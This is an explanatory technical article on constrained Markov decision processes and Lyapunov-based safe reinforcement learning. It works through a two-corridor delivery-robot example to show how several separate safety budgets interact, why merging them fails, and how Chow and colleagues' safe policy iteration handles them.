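# Several safety constraints in Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning: separate budgets and when they can all be met

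## What does it mean to give each safety cost its own budget?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. The designer supplies a numerical score, either a reward to collect or a cost to avoid, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to improve the expected total. In safe reinforcement learning, the designer also names certain kinds of harm and caps how much of each the agent may cause. Researchers usually model such problems as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which Eitan Altman set out at length in his 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Lyapunov-based methods are one family of algorithms for solving CMDPs. They take their name from the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to show that a system remains stable, and they turn a limit on a whole run of behaviour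 into a limit on each decision.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), which brought this tool to CMDPs, uses only one safety limit. In its test problem, a simulated vehicle crosses a 25-by-25 grid. Each move burns one unit of fuel, and each step on an obstacle counts as one unit of harm. The vehicle has to reach its goal in as few moves as possible, so fuel use is part of the task score. Only harm from obstacles has a limit, which in the standard setting is five units on average.

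An operator might well want to cap both. Altman's framework allowed for this from the start. The publisher, Routledge, describes Altman's book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as delays, loss probabilities and throughput. A second cap adds only one line to the problem statement, but it can greatly reduce the range of behaviours that remain available.

### The constrained decision process

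A Markov decision process has a set of states x, a set of actions a, and a probability P(x′|x, a) of landing in state x′ after taking action a in state x. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A run, or episode, begins in a fixed state x₀ and stops at a terminal state. A policy π is a rule for behaving: for every state it fixes a probability π(a|x) for each action. Each step carries a task cost c(x, a), which could be minutes or money, and the expected total task cost of a policy is

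C(π) = E[ Σₜ c(xₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sum covers every step until the run ends and the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within some fixed maximum time, which keeps these totals finite.

A CMDP adds m safety costs, d₁ to dₘ. Each one charges for a single kind of harm, and each has its own expected total and its own budget dᵢ₀, the most that the policy may spend of it in expectation:

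minimise C(π) subject to Dᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ dᵢ(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ₀ for every i from 1 to m.

Chow and colleagues define the safety cost by state alone, which suits an obstacle in a cell, whereas *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) lets it depend on the action too. Many learning papers, including *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), also discount later costs. These differences don't change how several budgets interact.

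Safety costs can measure different kinds of quantities. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazardous region, the expected total cost is the expected number of steps it spends there. Chow and colleagues show that adding one bit of memory, which switches the cost off after the first entry, makes the expected total equal the probability of ever entering the region. One budget may therefore limit a count, another a probability and a third an amount of energy, and the formalism provides no way to convert between them.

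The policies that meet every budget are the overlap of m sets, one for each limit. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) define them this way in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, then restrict themselves to one constraint "without loss of generality". That is reasonable for most of the definitions but less reasonable for the overlap, because two sets can each hold plenty of policies and still share very few or none. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that the overlap is not empty.

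### A robot and two corridors

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot has to pass through two corridors, one after the other. In each corridor it can go direct, which leads to 0.4 expected collisions and uses 1 unit of energy, or take a detour, which leads to 0.1 expected collisions and uses 3 units. The task cost is time. Going direct takes 1 minute in either corridor, but the detour takes 5 minutes in corridor 1 and only 2 minutes in corridor 2. If the robot doesn't choose at random, it has four possible policies.

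| Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Expected collisions | Energy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | direct | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| direct | detour | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| detour | direct | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| detour | detour | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |

The robot may also randomise. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities of going direct in the first and second corridor, and let q = p₁ + p₂ be the expected number of direct passages. Two detours give 0.2 collisions and use 6 units of energy. Each direct passage that replaces a detour adds 0.3 collisions and saves 2 units, so

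expected collisions = 0.2 + 0.3q, expected energy = 6 − 2q, expected minutes = 7 − 4p₁ − p₂.

Suppose the operator allows 0.5 expected collisions and 4 units of energy. The collision budget then requires q ≤ 1 and the energy budget requires q ≥ 1, so q must equal 1. When q = 1, the expected time is 6 − 3p₁ minutes, so the best choice is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. This policy goes direct where the detour is slow and takes the detour where it is quick, for an expected time of three minutes.

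Together, the two budgets leave the robot fewer options than either would alone. It could take two detours if only the collision budget applied, or the direct route twice if only the energy budget applied.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

In the robot example, every cost is a simple sum in p₁ and p₂ only because the robot visits both corridors whatever it does. In most problems, an early choice changes which states come later, so the expected costs are complicated functions of the action probabilities. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(x, a), the expected number of times during a run that the agent is in state x and takes action a. The robot's occupancy measure consists of four numbers: p₁ and 1 − p₁ for the two actions in corridor 1, and p₂ and 1 − p₂ for those in corridor 2.

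With this description every expected total becomes a weighted sum. The expectation of a sum of charges is the sum of their expectations, and each charge contributes its size times the expected number of times the agent incurs it. Efroni and colleagues give the short derivation, whose result is

C(π) = Σ ρ(x, a) c(x, a) and Dᵢ(π) = Σ ρ(x, a) dᵢ(x, a),

with both sums taken over all pairs of state and action.

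Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers have to respect the way the agent moves through the states. For each non-terminal state x, the expected number of times the agent acts there must equal the expected number of times it arrives, plus one if the run starts there:

Σₐ ρ(x, a) = 1{x = x₀} + Σ P(x|x′, a′) ρ(x′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all previous states x′ and actions a′. When runs are sure to end, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. A table that satisfies them can be turned back into a policy by dividing within each state, π(a|x) = ρ(x, a) / Σ_b ρ(x, b). The choice of action is arbitrary in any state that the agent never visits.

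The flow conditions, the task cost and the budgets are all linear in ρ, so the problem is a linear program. Reliable solvers for such programs have existed for decades. The program minimises Σ ρc over all non-negative ρ that satisfy the flow conditions and the m inequalities Σ ρdᵢ ≤ dᵢ₀. Chow and colleagues, who take the result from Altman's book, write it with one such inequality, and Efroni and colleagues write it with one for each constraint. The achievable occupancies form a convex set with flat sides, and each budget makes a straight cut through it, removing the occupancies that exceed that budget. The set that remains after all m cuts is also convex with flat sides, but it may be empty.

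For the robot, the body is the square of all pairs (p₁, p₂) between 0 and 1, and the four rows of the table are its corners. The diagonal p₁ + p₂ = 1 divides the square into two halves. The collision budget allows the half containing the corner with two detours, and the energy budget allows the other half, with both including the diagonal. Only points on the diagonal therefore satisfy both budgets, and time is lowest at its endpoint (1, 0).

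The linear program for the vehicle on the grid is of the same kind but larger. With 625 cells and four moves in each, it has roughly 2,500 unknowns, and a separate fuel budget would add one inequality. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the approach beyond processes in which every policy is sure to finish, provided every step has a strictly positive cost, and applies it to routing problems with several costs. The program needs known transition probabilities, and Chow and colleagues point out that it has no obvious extension to a learner without them. They also note that it handles only finite sets of states and actions and takes a lot of computation when these are large. Learning algorithms for CMDPs exist largely to get around these limits, but the linear program remains the standard for what they should find.

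The cuts also show why a good policy may have to choose at random. If we tighten the collision budget to 0.35 and relax the energy budget to 5, the robot needs q = 0.5. None of the four deterministic policies achieves this, because their values of q are 0, 1 and 2. The fastest policy that meets both budgets goes direct in corridor 1 half the time and always takes the detour in corridor 2, which takes five minutes. In the square, this policy is the midpoint of an edge, where the cuts have created a new corner.

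The number of budgets limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, study total undiscounted costs, as in the robot example. They prove that the corners of the set of finite occupancy measures all come from deterministic policies. With J constraints, non-negative costs and some mild conditions, there is then an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies. Older results for other ways of totalling costs are similar. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that with K constraints the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. For discounted totals, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that M constraints require at most M more actions than a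 deterministic policy uses. Each extra budget therefore adds at most about one random choice to the best policy, so the added randomness is not the main difficulty with several budgets.

Constraints also make decisions at different states depend on each other. Without constraints, an agent can work backwards from the end of the run and pick the best action in each state separately. Efroni and colleagues note that this principle may fail once there are constraints. For example, the robot gets through corridor 2 faster by going direct, but whether it can do so within the collision budget depends on how often it goes direct in corridor 1.

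### Why one merged budget is no substitute

Since a single budget is easier to handle than two, it is natural to try adding the harms together. Collisions and energy have different units, but each can be divided by its own budget, so that 1 means "fully spent". With the budgets of 0.5 and 4, the merged quantity is

(0.2 + 0.3q)/0.5 + (6 − 2q)/4 = 1.9 + 0.1q.

A policy that meets both budgets keeps each term at or below 1, so a cap of 2 on the sum allows every acceptable policy. But it also allows some policies that exceed one of the budgets. With q = 0, the robot takes both detours and uses 6 units of energy, 50% more than the operator allowed. The sum is still only 1.9, because the reduction in collisions offsets the extra energy.

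The cautious alternative is to cap the sum at 1. Neither term can be negative, so neither can then exceed 1, and both budgets are met. But the smallest sum that any policy achieves is 1.9, so no policy satisfies the merged constraint, even though q = 1 meets both original budgets.

No cap in between works better, because any cap below 1.9 rejects all policies and any cap of 1.9 or more admits q = 0. Changing the weights does not help either. Any weighted sum of collisions and energy is a linear function of q, so a cap on it can only keep the policies on one side of some threshold (or all of them, or none). The acceptable policies are at q = 1, in the middle of the range, so isolating them requires one constraint that excludes smaller values of q and another that excludes larger ones.

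A robot that minimises travel time under the looser cap would still stay within the energy budget. The cap of 2 amounts to q ≤ 1, and the fastest policy that satisfies it is again to go direct in corridor 1 and take the detour in corridor 2. This happens only because detours are slow, so the task cost discourages the overspending that the cap permits. If the task rewarded detours, for example by having the robot scan the shelves along them, the robot could take both under the same cap and exceed the energy budget by 2 units.

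A related shortcut drops the caps and adds the harms to the objective, each with a weight. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that treat safety as one more objective in this way, and object that whether the resulting policy is safe depends on the chosen weights. In the robot example, if each collision counts as 10 minutes and energy counts as nothing, the robot that minimises the total chooses the correct policy. At 2 minutes per collision, it goes direct twice and has 0.8 expected collisions. At 20 minutes, it takes both detours and uses 6 units of energy. A workable weight exists, but the designer cannot derive it from the budgets because it depends on how much time each detour takes, which the agent was supposed to learn.

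The designer also can't find the best policies for the task first and remove the unsafe ones afterwards. Li and colleagues make this point for agents with several task objectives, where an unsafe policy can beat one of the best safe policies on every objective. The robot's single fastest policy is to go direct twice, which breaks the collision budget, so removing it leaves the designer with no policies to choose from.

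Merging budgets is the right choice when the harms are interchangeable. If the robot's motors and heater draw on the same battery, one energy budget is better than two because the robot can then shift energy to where it is most useful. Separate budgets are for harms that the operator does not want traded against each other, and the mathematics cannot determine which harms those are.

### A budget holds on average

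Each Dᵢ(π) is an expectation, so a policy meets a budget when the average over many runs stays within the limit. Individual runs can exceed it, and may do so often. Suppose that each corridor can produce at most one collision, so that 0.4 and 0.1 are the probabilities of a collision. The robot that goes direct and then takes the detour has exactly 0.5 expected collisions and meets its budget. It has no collisions in 54 per cent of runs (0.6 × 0.9) and at least one in the other 46 per cent, including 4 per cent in which it collides twice.

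The spread can also differ between policies with the same average. The direct-then-detour robot uses 4 units of energy in every run. A second robot, which tosses a fresh coin in each corridor, also averages 4 units, but it uses 2 units in a quarter of its runs and 6 in another quarter. A third robot tosses one coin at the entrance and makes the same choice in both corridors, so it uses either 2 or 6 units. The second and third robots have identical occupancy measures, with all four numbers equal to one half, so the linear program cannot distinguish them. If the battery holds 4 units, it runs out in a quarter of the second robot's runs and half of the third's, although both robots satisfy the energy budget.

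An operator cares about the average for costs such as machine wear or a monthly fuel bill, but an average is a poor fit for harms that a single excess can cause. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where exceeding the torque limit even once can irreversibly damage the motors. Such cases call for a stricter constraint that holds at every step.

Learning can add a second layer of averaging, over the successive policies an agent tries. Efroni and colleagues separate two ways of scoring budget violations during training. The first adds up only the amounts over budget, while the second adds up the signed differences between cost and budget, so that a policy under budget in one episode can offset a policy over budget in another. For the two algorithms they analyse that adjust a penalty weight on each constraint, they could prove bounds only on the signed total. An agent can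 have a low signed total even if many of the policies it ran were over budget.

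## How does the Lyapunov method turn one budget into a limit at every state?

A budget applies to a whole run, but the agent chooses one action at a time. The Lyapunov method replaces the budget with a limit at every state on the harm still to come. The limits are chosen so that a policy that respects each of them for one step also meets the budget over the whole run. Chow and colleagues developed the method in 2018 for a single safety cost d with budget d₀.

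### An idea from control engineering

In control engineering, a Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls as the system runs. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a ball rolling on a flat surface. Friction drains the ball's kinetic energy, so the ball must eventually stop, even if nobody knows where. An engineer who finds such a function can prove a long-run property of the system by checking single steps.

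In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) identify Perkins and Barto's work as the earliest to use Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning. Perkins and Barto restrict the agent to actions that lower a suitable function L. Suppose that L is positive outside some target set of states, and that every available action either takes the system into the target set or lowers L by at least Δ. From a state s, the system then reaches the target within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, because otherwise L would have fallen to zero or below while the system was still outside the target, where L must be positive. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the available actions, so the guarantee holds even while it explores at random.

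In Perkins and Barto's method, the designer has to find L by hand, which they admit may be difficult. They also accept that the restriction may exclude other satisfactory behaviours that would do better at the task. Chow and colleagues instead compute L from a policy that already meets the budget, though the restriction may still exclude good behaviours.

### A limit on the harm still to come

The method starts from a baseline policy π_B whose expected total safety cost is within the budget. With one safety cost and a known environment, we can find a baseline by computing the policy that minimises this expected cost, ignoring the task. If that policy exceeds the budget, no policy meets it. Let D_B(x) be the baseline's expected total safety cost from state x onwards.

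A Lyapunov function L gives every state a non-negative number and satisfies three conditions:

- L(x) = 0 at the terminal state.
- L(x₀) ≤ d₀ at the initial state.
- At every other state x, including x₀, Σₐ π_B(a|x) [ d(x) + Σ P(x′|x, a) L(x′) ] ≤ L(x), where the inner sum runs over next states x′.

The third condition requires the limit at x to be at least the harm at x plus the limit at the next state, averaged over the baseline's actions and the random transitions. Let T_π[L](x) be this averaged sum with any policy π in place of the baseline π_B. T_π is a Bellman operator, the basic tool of dynamic programming.

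L permits a policy π if T_π[L](x) ≤ L(x) at every non-terminal state x. Each inequality involves only the action probabilities at its own state and is linear in them. The baseline policy satisfies all the inequalities by construction.

Every permitted policy meets the budget, and the proof is short. Let the agent follow a permitted policy from x₀. The condition at x₀ gives

L(x₀) ≥ E[ d(x₀) + L(x₁) ].

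The same condition holds at x₁, whichever state that turns out to be, so L(x₁) is at least the expected value of d(x₁) + L(x₂). Substituting this gives

L(x₀) ≥ E[ d(x₀) + d(x₁) + L(x₂) ].

Each further application of the operator moves one more step of real cost into the sum and pushes the remaining limit one step later. After k applications,

L(x₀) ≥ E[ d(x₀) + … + d(xₖ₋₁) + L(xₖ) ].

Every run ends within some maximum number of steps, and L is zero at the terminal state. Once k reaches that maximum, only the expected harm remains, so D_π(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀. The same argument works from any starting state x, so L(x) is an upper bound on the expected harm from x onwards under a permitted policy.

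The simplest Lyapunov function is D_B itself, which satisfies the third condition with equality. But it only permits policies that are at least as safe as the baseline from every state, so any slack goes unused. Take the delivery robot with its collision budget of 0.5 and no energy budget, and let the baseline be two detours. The baseline expects 0.2 collisions. With L = D_B, the robot may never go direct in either corridor, although the budget has 0.3 collisions to spare. (The robot's safety cost depends on the action as well as the state, so d(x, a) replaces d(x) in the formulas. The proof is unchanged.)

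### Sharing out the slack

To use the slack, Chow and colleagues raise L above D_B. They add an auxiliary cost ε(x) to the safety cost at each state and let L be the baseline's expected total of the two:

L(x) = E[ Σₜ ( d(xₜ) + ε(xₜ) ) ], for a run of π_B that starts at x.

The auxiliary cost does not represent any actual harm. It is an allowance, as the condition for permitted policies shows when L is written out in full:

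Σₐ ( π(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) [ d(x) + Σ P(x′|x, a) L(x′) ] ≤ ε(x).

The left side is the extra harm the new policy causes by departing from the baseline at x, where L measures future harm. This extra harm can be at most ε(x).

The allowances must also fit within the budget. If N(x) is the expected number of times the baseline visits x in a run, L(x₀) ≤ d₀ is equivalent to

Σ N(x) ε(x) ≤ d₀ − D_B(x₀),

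where the right side is the slack. The robot passes through each corridor exactly once, so its two allowances can add up to 0.3 at most. Since each direct passage adds 0.3 expected collisions, an allowance of ε₁ in corridor 1 permits the robot to go direct there with probability up to ε₁/0.3, and corridor 2 works in the same way. The table shows three ways to divide the slack.

| Allowance in corridor 1 | Allowance in corridor 2 | Permitted chances of going direct | Fastest permitted policy | Minutes |
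|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | p₁ ≤ 1, p₂ = 0 | direct, then detour | 3 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | p₁ ≤ 0.5, p₂ ≤ 0.5 | toss a coin in each corridor | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | p₁ = 0, p₂ ≤ 1 | detour, then direct | 6 |

All three policies have an expected collision count of exactly 0.5, but only the one in the top row is as fast as the budget allows. How the slack is divided therefore greatly affects the robot's performance on the task, but not whether it meets its budget.

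Chow and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that an ideal auxiliary cost exists. With it, L(x) equals the harm that an optimal policy π* expects from x onwards, at every state. Its value is

ε(x) = Σₐ ( π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) Σ P(x′|x, a) D*(x′),

where D* is the expected total safety cost of π*. (Their appendix prints the difference between the policies the other way round, a slip that does not affect the rest of the argument.) With the robot's action-dependent costs included, the formula gives 0.3 in corridor 1 and 0 in corridor 2, which is the top row of the table. But the formula requires π*, which is exactly what the algorithm is trying to find.

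Their practical substitute is a linear program that maximises the sum of ε(x) over all states, while keeping every ε(x) non-negative and the visit-weighted total within the slack. They reason that larger allowances permit more policies and so are more likely to include an optimal one. This is only a heuristic, because the objective gives allowance the same weight in every state and does not take the task into account. For the robot, the allowances in each of the table's three rows sum to 0.3, so all three rows are solutions of the program.

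When the baseline visits some states more often than others, the solution is more lopsided. A unit of allowance at x uses up N(x) units of slack, so the cheapest place to put it is the state that the baseline visits least. The program's extreme solution puts the entire slack there:

ε(x) = slack / N(x) at the least-visited state, and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the robot's baseline entered some storeroom in only one run out of a hundred. With a slack of 0.3, the allowance in the storeroom would be 30 collisions, so the robot could do almost anything there, but it would have no allowance anywhere else. It could not choose to enter the storeroom more often unless it reduced the harm elsewhere, because the storeroom's high limit counts as expected harm at the states leading to it. If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution.

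The alternative is to require the same allowance at every state. The baseline then collects ε at each step, so its expected total is ε times the expected length of the run, and the largest constant that fits is

ε = slack / (expected length of a run under the baseline).

If the expected length is hard to compute, using the maximum length instead gives a smaller but still valid allowance. For example, a slack of 5 allows 0.1 per step if the baseline takes 50 steps on average, but only 0.025 if the calculation uses a maximum of 200. With a constant allowance, L(x) equals D_B(x) plus ε times the baseline's expected number of steps from x. An action that leads to a longer route therefore uses up some of the allowance even if the extra steps are harmless.

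Discounting simplifies the constant solution. If a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size, with γ below 1, then a constant ε adds up to ε/(1 − γ) over an unlimited run, so the largest constant is (1 − γ) times the slack. L then equals D_B plus the slack at every state. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 5, the allowance is 0.05 per step. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) uses this version when extending the method to continuous actions, such as a robot's speed.

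### Safe policy iteration

A single update can only use the slack that the first baseline left. Chow and colleagues therefore repeat the process, with each new policy serving as the next baseline. They call the algorithm safe policy iteration. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's safety cost and slack, solve the linear program for ε, and build L.
2. Compute the current policy's expected task cost from every state.
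3. At each state, choose the action probabilities that minimise the immediate task cost plus the expected task cost from the next state, subject to the limit that L sets there.

If the first policy meets the budget, so does every later one. The current policy always satisfies its own Lyapunov conditions, so step 3 always has at least one solution. Any solution is a permitted policy, so it meets the budget by the earlier proof. This matters because a learning agent has to act with its intermediate policies as well as the final one.

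The new policy's expected task cost is also never higher than the current policy's, whatever the starting state. Let V(x) be the current policy's expected task cost from x. The current action probabilities are among the options in step 3, and using them for one step and then following the current policy gives an expected task cost of exactly V(x). Using the new probabilities for that one step instead therefore gives at most V(x). Applying this inequality repeatedly, as in the safety proof, shows that the new policy's total expected task cost from x is at most V(x).

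Chow and colleagues prove that the sequence of policies converges if the algorithm adds a strictly concave term to the linear program and a strictly convex term to the policy update. Without these regularisers, the task cost still converges, but the policy could keep switching between equally good alternatives. In the published version, they explain that the regularisers mainly break ties, and they suggest a small entropy term, which favours evenly spread choices.

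The algorithm doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, and the robot example shows how it can get stuck. An entropy term breaks the tie between the three divisions of slack in favour of the even one, so the first update takes the robot from always detouring to going direct half the time in each corridor. Its expected time falls from 7 minutes to 4.5. The new policy uses the whole budget, which leaves no slack for the next update. The robot could save time by going direct more often in corridor 1 and less often in corridor 2, but the limit in corridor 1 rules that out, because going direct less often in corridor 2 doesn't raise that limit during the same update. The robot would first have to switch to a slower policy with fewer collisions, and the algorithm never accepts an update that increases expected time. The policy therefore stays at 4.5 minutes, although a three-minute policy meets the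 same budget.

Chow and colleagues do not guarantee that the algorithm finds an optimal policy, but they report that it often comes close in practice. They also give a variant, safe value iteration, which updates its estimates of the task cost without fully evaluating each policy. They prove that this variant converges and that every policy it produces meets the budget, but not that each policy is at least as good as the one before.

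### When an optimal policy is among those permitted

There is one condition under which the method does find an optimal policy. It uses an upper bound on the ideal auxiliary cost, which depends on how far the baseline is from π*. At each state, the total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0 if they behave identically there and 1 if they never choose the same action. Let D_max be the largest safety cost of a single step and T the maximum length of a run. The ideal auxiliary cost at x then lies between −ε*(x) and ε*(x), where

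ε*(x) = 2 T D_max × (distance between π* and π_B at x).

Assumption 1 requires ε*(x), at every state, to be no larger than either of two quantities:

slack / T and D_max (T D_max − D̄) / (T D_max + D̄),

where D̄ is the largest expected safety cost that any policy could incur from any state. The bound of slack / T ensures that the allowances fit within the budget even on the longest run. The other bound ensures that π* satisfies the Lyapunov condition at every state. Under this assumption, Theorem 1 states that the L built from ε* is a valid Lyapunov function and that the policies it permits include an optimal one.

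Once L is fixed, each state has its own set of permitted action probabilities, so the budget no longer links decisions at different states. Dynamic programming can then pick the best permitted choice at each state. By Theorem 2, the result is an optimal policy for the original problem under Assumption 1. Chow and colleagues describe this as the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with Bellman's principle, which underlies dynamic programming.

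This assumption is very demanding. On the vehicle's grid, runs last up to 200 steps. Even if the baseline never touched an obstacle and had the whole budget of 5 as slack, ε* could be at most 5/200 = 0.025, so the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy could be at most 0.025/400, or 1 in 16,000, at every state. A deterministic baseline that chose a different action from a deterministic optimal policy at a single state would violate the assumption. The requirement also tightens as the slack shrinks. A good policy often uses its whole budget, and a baseline with no slack must already be optimal.

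Chow and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to check, because that requires estimating the distance to an unknown policy. They use the theorem mainly to justify repeated updates, because the permitted set should contain the optimum once the current policy is close enough to an optimal one. But the updates are not guaranteed to get that close, as the example of the robot's coin tosses shows. In addition, the theorem is about the allowance ε*, while the algorithm uses the solution of its linear program.

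In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) estimate at each state how much harm the agent has incurred so far, add the harm still to come, and require the sum to stay within the budget. To prove that each new policy is safe, they assume that an update changes the action probabilities at any state by a distance of at most slack / (2 D_max T²), almost the same quantity as before but used here as a limit on the update. On the grid this is again 1 in 16,000 at best. Chow and colleagues need no such limit for their safety guarantee, because L is valid however far the new policy moves. Satija and colleagues also note that their limits are generally stricter than the original budget, and leave open how much this reduces performance.

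Satija and colleagues object that the Lyapunov method has to solve a linear program at every step of policy evaluation or use heuristics that give up its theoretical guarantees. The constant allowance avoids the linear program but still keeps the safety guarantee if the agent knows the baseline's costs and run lengths exactly, because it satisfies the same constraint on the slack. Having to estimate these quantities introduces errors.

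### Tests on a grid

Chow and colleagues tested the method on their 25-by-25 grid, with harm from obstacles as the only safety cost in every experiment. The vehicle starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching a goal at a random position on the opposite side. With probability 0.05, a move goes to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. They averaged each experiment over 20 trials.

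In the planning experiments, the algorithms had an exact model of the environment. The budget was 5, and the share of cells with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5. All methods started from the policy that minimises the safety cost. The comparison methods included the exact linear program over occupancy measures, a Lagrangian method that penalises the safety cost, and two surrogates, which replace the budget with a stricter constraint that is easier to handle.

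The step-wise surrogate divides the budget by the maximum number of steps in a run and requires the expected harm of each next step to stay below that share. With a budget of 5 and 200 steps, the share is 0.025. A vehicle therefore cannot deliberately cross one obstacle to avoid a long detour, even if the rest of its route is clear. The constant Lyapunov allowance can be just as small, but it limits only the harm added relative to the baseline, so the agent can always do what the baseline does.

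The super-martingale surrogate, which comes from earlier work by Gábor and Kalmár, replaces the expected harm still to come with a cautious overestimate. For each action, it takes the larger of the budget and the expected harm, then averages these values over the actions. An action that is well within the budget therefore cannot offset one that exceeds it. The overestimate is never below the full budget until the run ends, so any harm at a step that cannot end the run pushes the overestimate over the budget at that state. The planner first finds the policies that minimise this overestimate, then chooses the best of them for the task.

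Chow and colleagues ran both surrogates with policy iteration and with value iteration. All four versions met the budget but barely improved on the initial policy's return. Safe policy iteration met the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also always met the budget. It was close to optimal when obstacles were sparse, but numerical instability worsened its performance as they became denser. The Lagrangian method usually came close to the optimal return but began to exceed the budget at higher densities.

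The comparison of computing time used a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells. One policy update over all states took about 25 seconds in either Lyapunov algorithm, while the exact linear program took more than 9,500 seconds. The linear program only has to run once, however, whereas safe policy iteration needed 60 iterations, or about 1,500 seconds of policy updates, and safe value iteration needed around 200, or about 5,000 seconds. The Lyapunov algorithms were therefore roughly six times and twice as fast, respectively, but the linear program returns an optimal policy. Their advantage should grow with the number of states, because the paper's bound on the linear program's running time grows with the cube of that number, while its bound for each Lyapunov iteration grows with the square.

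For the learning experiments, in which the environment was no longer known, Chow and colleagues built two algorithms, safe DQN and safe DPI, which are versions of value iteration and policy iteration that use neural networks. Both learn separate critics for the task cost, the safety cost and the time until the run ends. The last two critics are enough to compute the constant allowance and the resulting L. At each state in a batch of past experience, the algorithm solves the small constrained problem for the best permitted action probabilities. It then trains the policy network to reproduce them, a step called policy distillation.

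They ran these algorithms with budgets of 1 and 5. In one version the agent observed its position on the grid, and in the other it saw an image of the whole map. They compared the results with those of the same algorithms without a safety constraint and of Lagrangian versions whose penalty weight they had tuned by an extensive search. The Lyapunov agents learned to reach the goal, in some cases with returns similar to those of the unconstrained agents. Once the Lyapunov agents had found a policy within the budget, all their later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and were more likely to exceed the budget during training.

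The theory does not cover these results. The proof of safety requires a first policy that meets the budget, but in the learning experiments Chow and colleagues started from a randomised one to make the task harder. The proof also requires exact values for the safety cost, whereas the agents relied on critics that were still learning. The agents' record after finding a safe policy is therefore experimental evidence that the method tolerates some error, on a small grid with one kind of harm.

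## Which guarantees survive when there are several costs?

Most of the guarantees carry over to several budgets if the method starts from one policy that meets all of them and knows that policy's costs exactly. Every permitted policy then meets every budget, each update has at least one solution, and no update makes the task cost worse. The guarantee of an optimal policy, which already depended on a severe condition, can only become harder to obtain as budgets are added.

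Like the 2018 results of Chow and colleagues, most later work covers only one safety cost. Satija and colleagues use a single budget, as do Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*. Kushwaha and Biron's review defines a CMDP with any number of costs but presents the Lyapunov method with one. The extension to several costs applies the 2018 proofs to each cost in turn and is not itself a published theorem. One published method, from *TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps a Lyapunov function for each of several constraints, but it uses a different condition and has a weaker guarantee.

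### One Lyapunov function for each cost

Let π_B be a baseline policy that meets all m budgets. Each safety cost dᵢ gets its own auxiliary cost εᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and its own Lyapunov function,

Lᵢ(x) = E[ Σₜ ( dᵢ(xₜ, aₜ) + εᵢ(xₜ) ) ], for a run of π_B that starts at x.

The allowances for each cost must fit within the slack of its budget:

Σ N(x) εᵢ(x) ≤ dᵢ₀ − Dᵢ(π_B).

A policy π belongs to the permitted set if, at every non-terminal state x and for every i from 1 to m,

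Σₐ π(a|x) [ dᵢ(x, a) + Σ P(x′|x, a) Lᵢ(x′) ] ≤ Lᵢ(x).

At each state, the permitted action probabilities are therefore the overlap of m sets, one for each cost.

N(x), the expected number of visits to x, depends on the baseline and not on the cost, so it is the same for every cost. Each cost can have a different slack and divide it among the states differently. But if each εᵢ comes from the linear program that maximises the sum of the allowances, its extreme solution puts the whole slack of every budget on the same state, the one the baseline visits least.

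The delivery robot illustrates the overlap. Suppose the operator relaxes both budgets slightly, to 0.6 expected collisions and 5 units of energy, and the baseline goes direct with probability 0.5 in each corridor. The baseline averages 0.5 collisions and 4 units of energy, which leaves slacks of 0.1 collisions and 1 unit. In each corridor, a collision allowance of ε lets the robot raise its probability of going direct by up to ε/0.3, and an energy allowance of ε lets it lower that probability by up to ε/2, so the permitted probabilities form an interval around 0.5. The table shows three ways to divide the slacks between the corridors, with corridor 1's allowance listed first.

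| Collision allowances | Energy allowances | Permitted p₁ | Permitted p₂ | Fastest permitted policy, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.67 | 3.67 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.5 | 3.17 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.83 | 4.17 |

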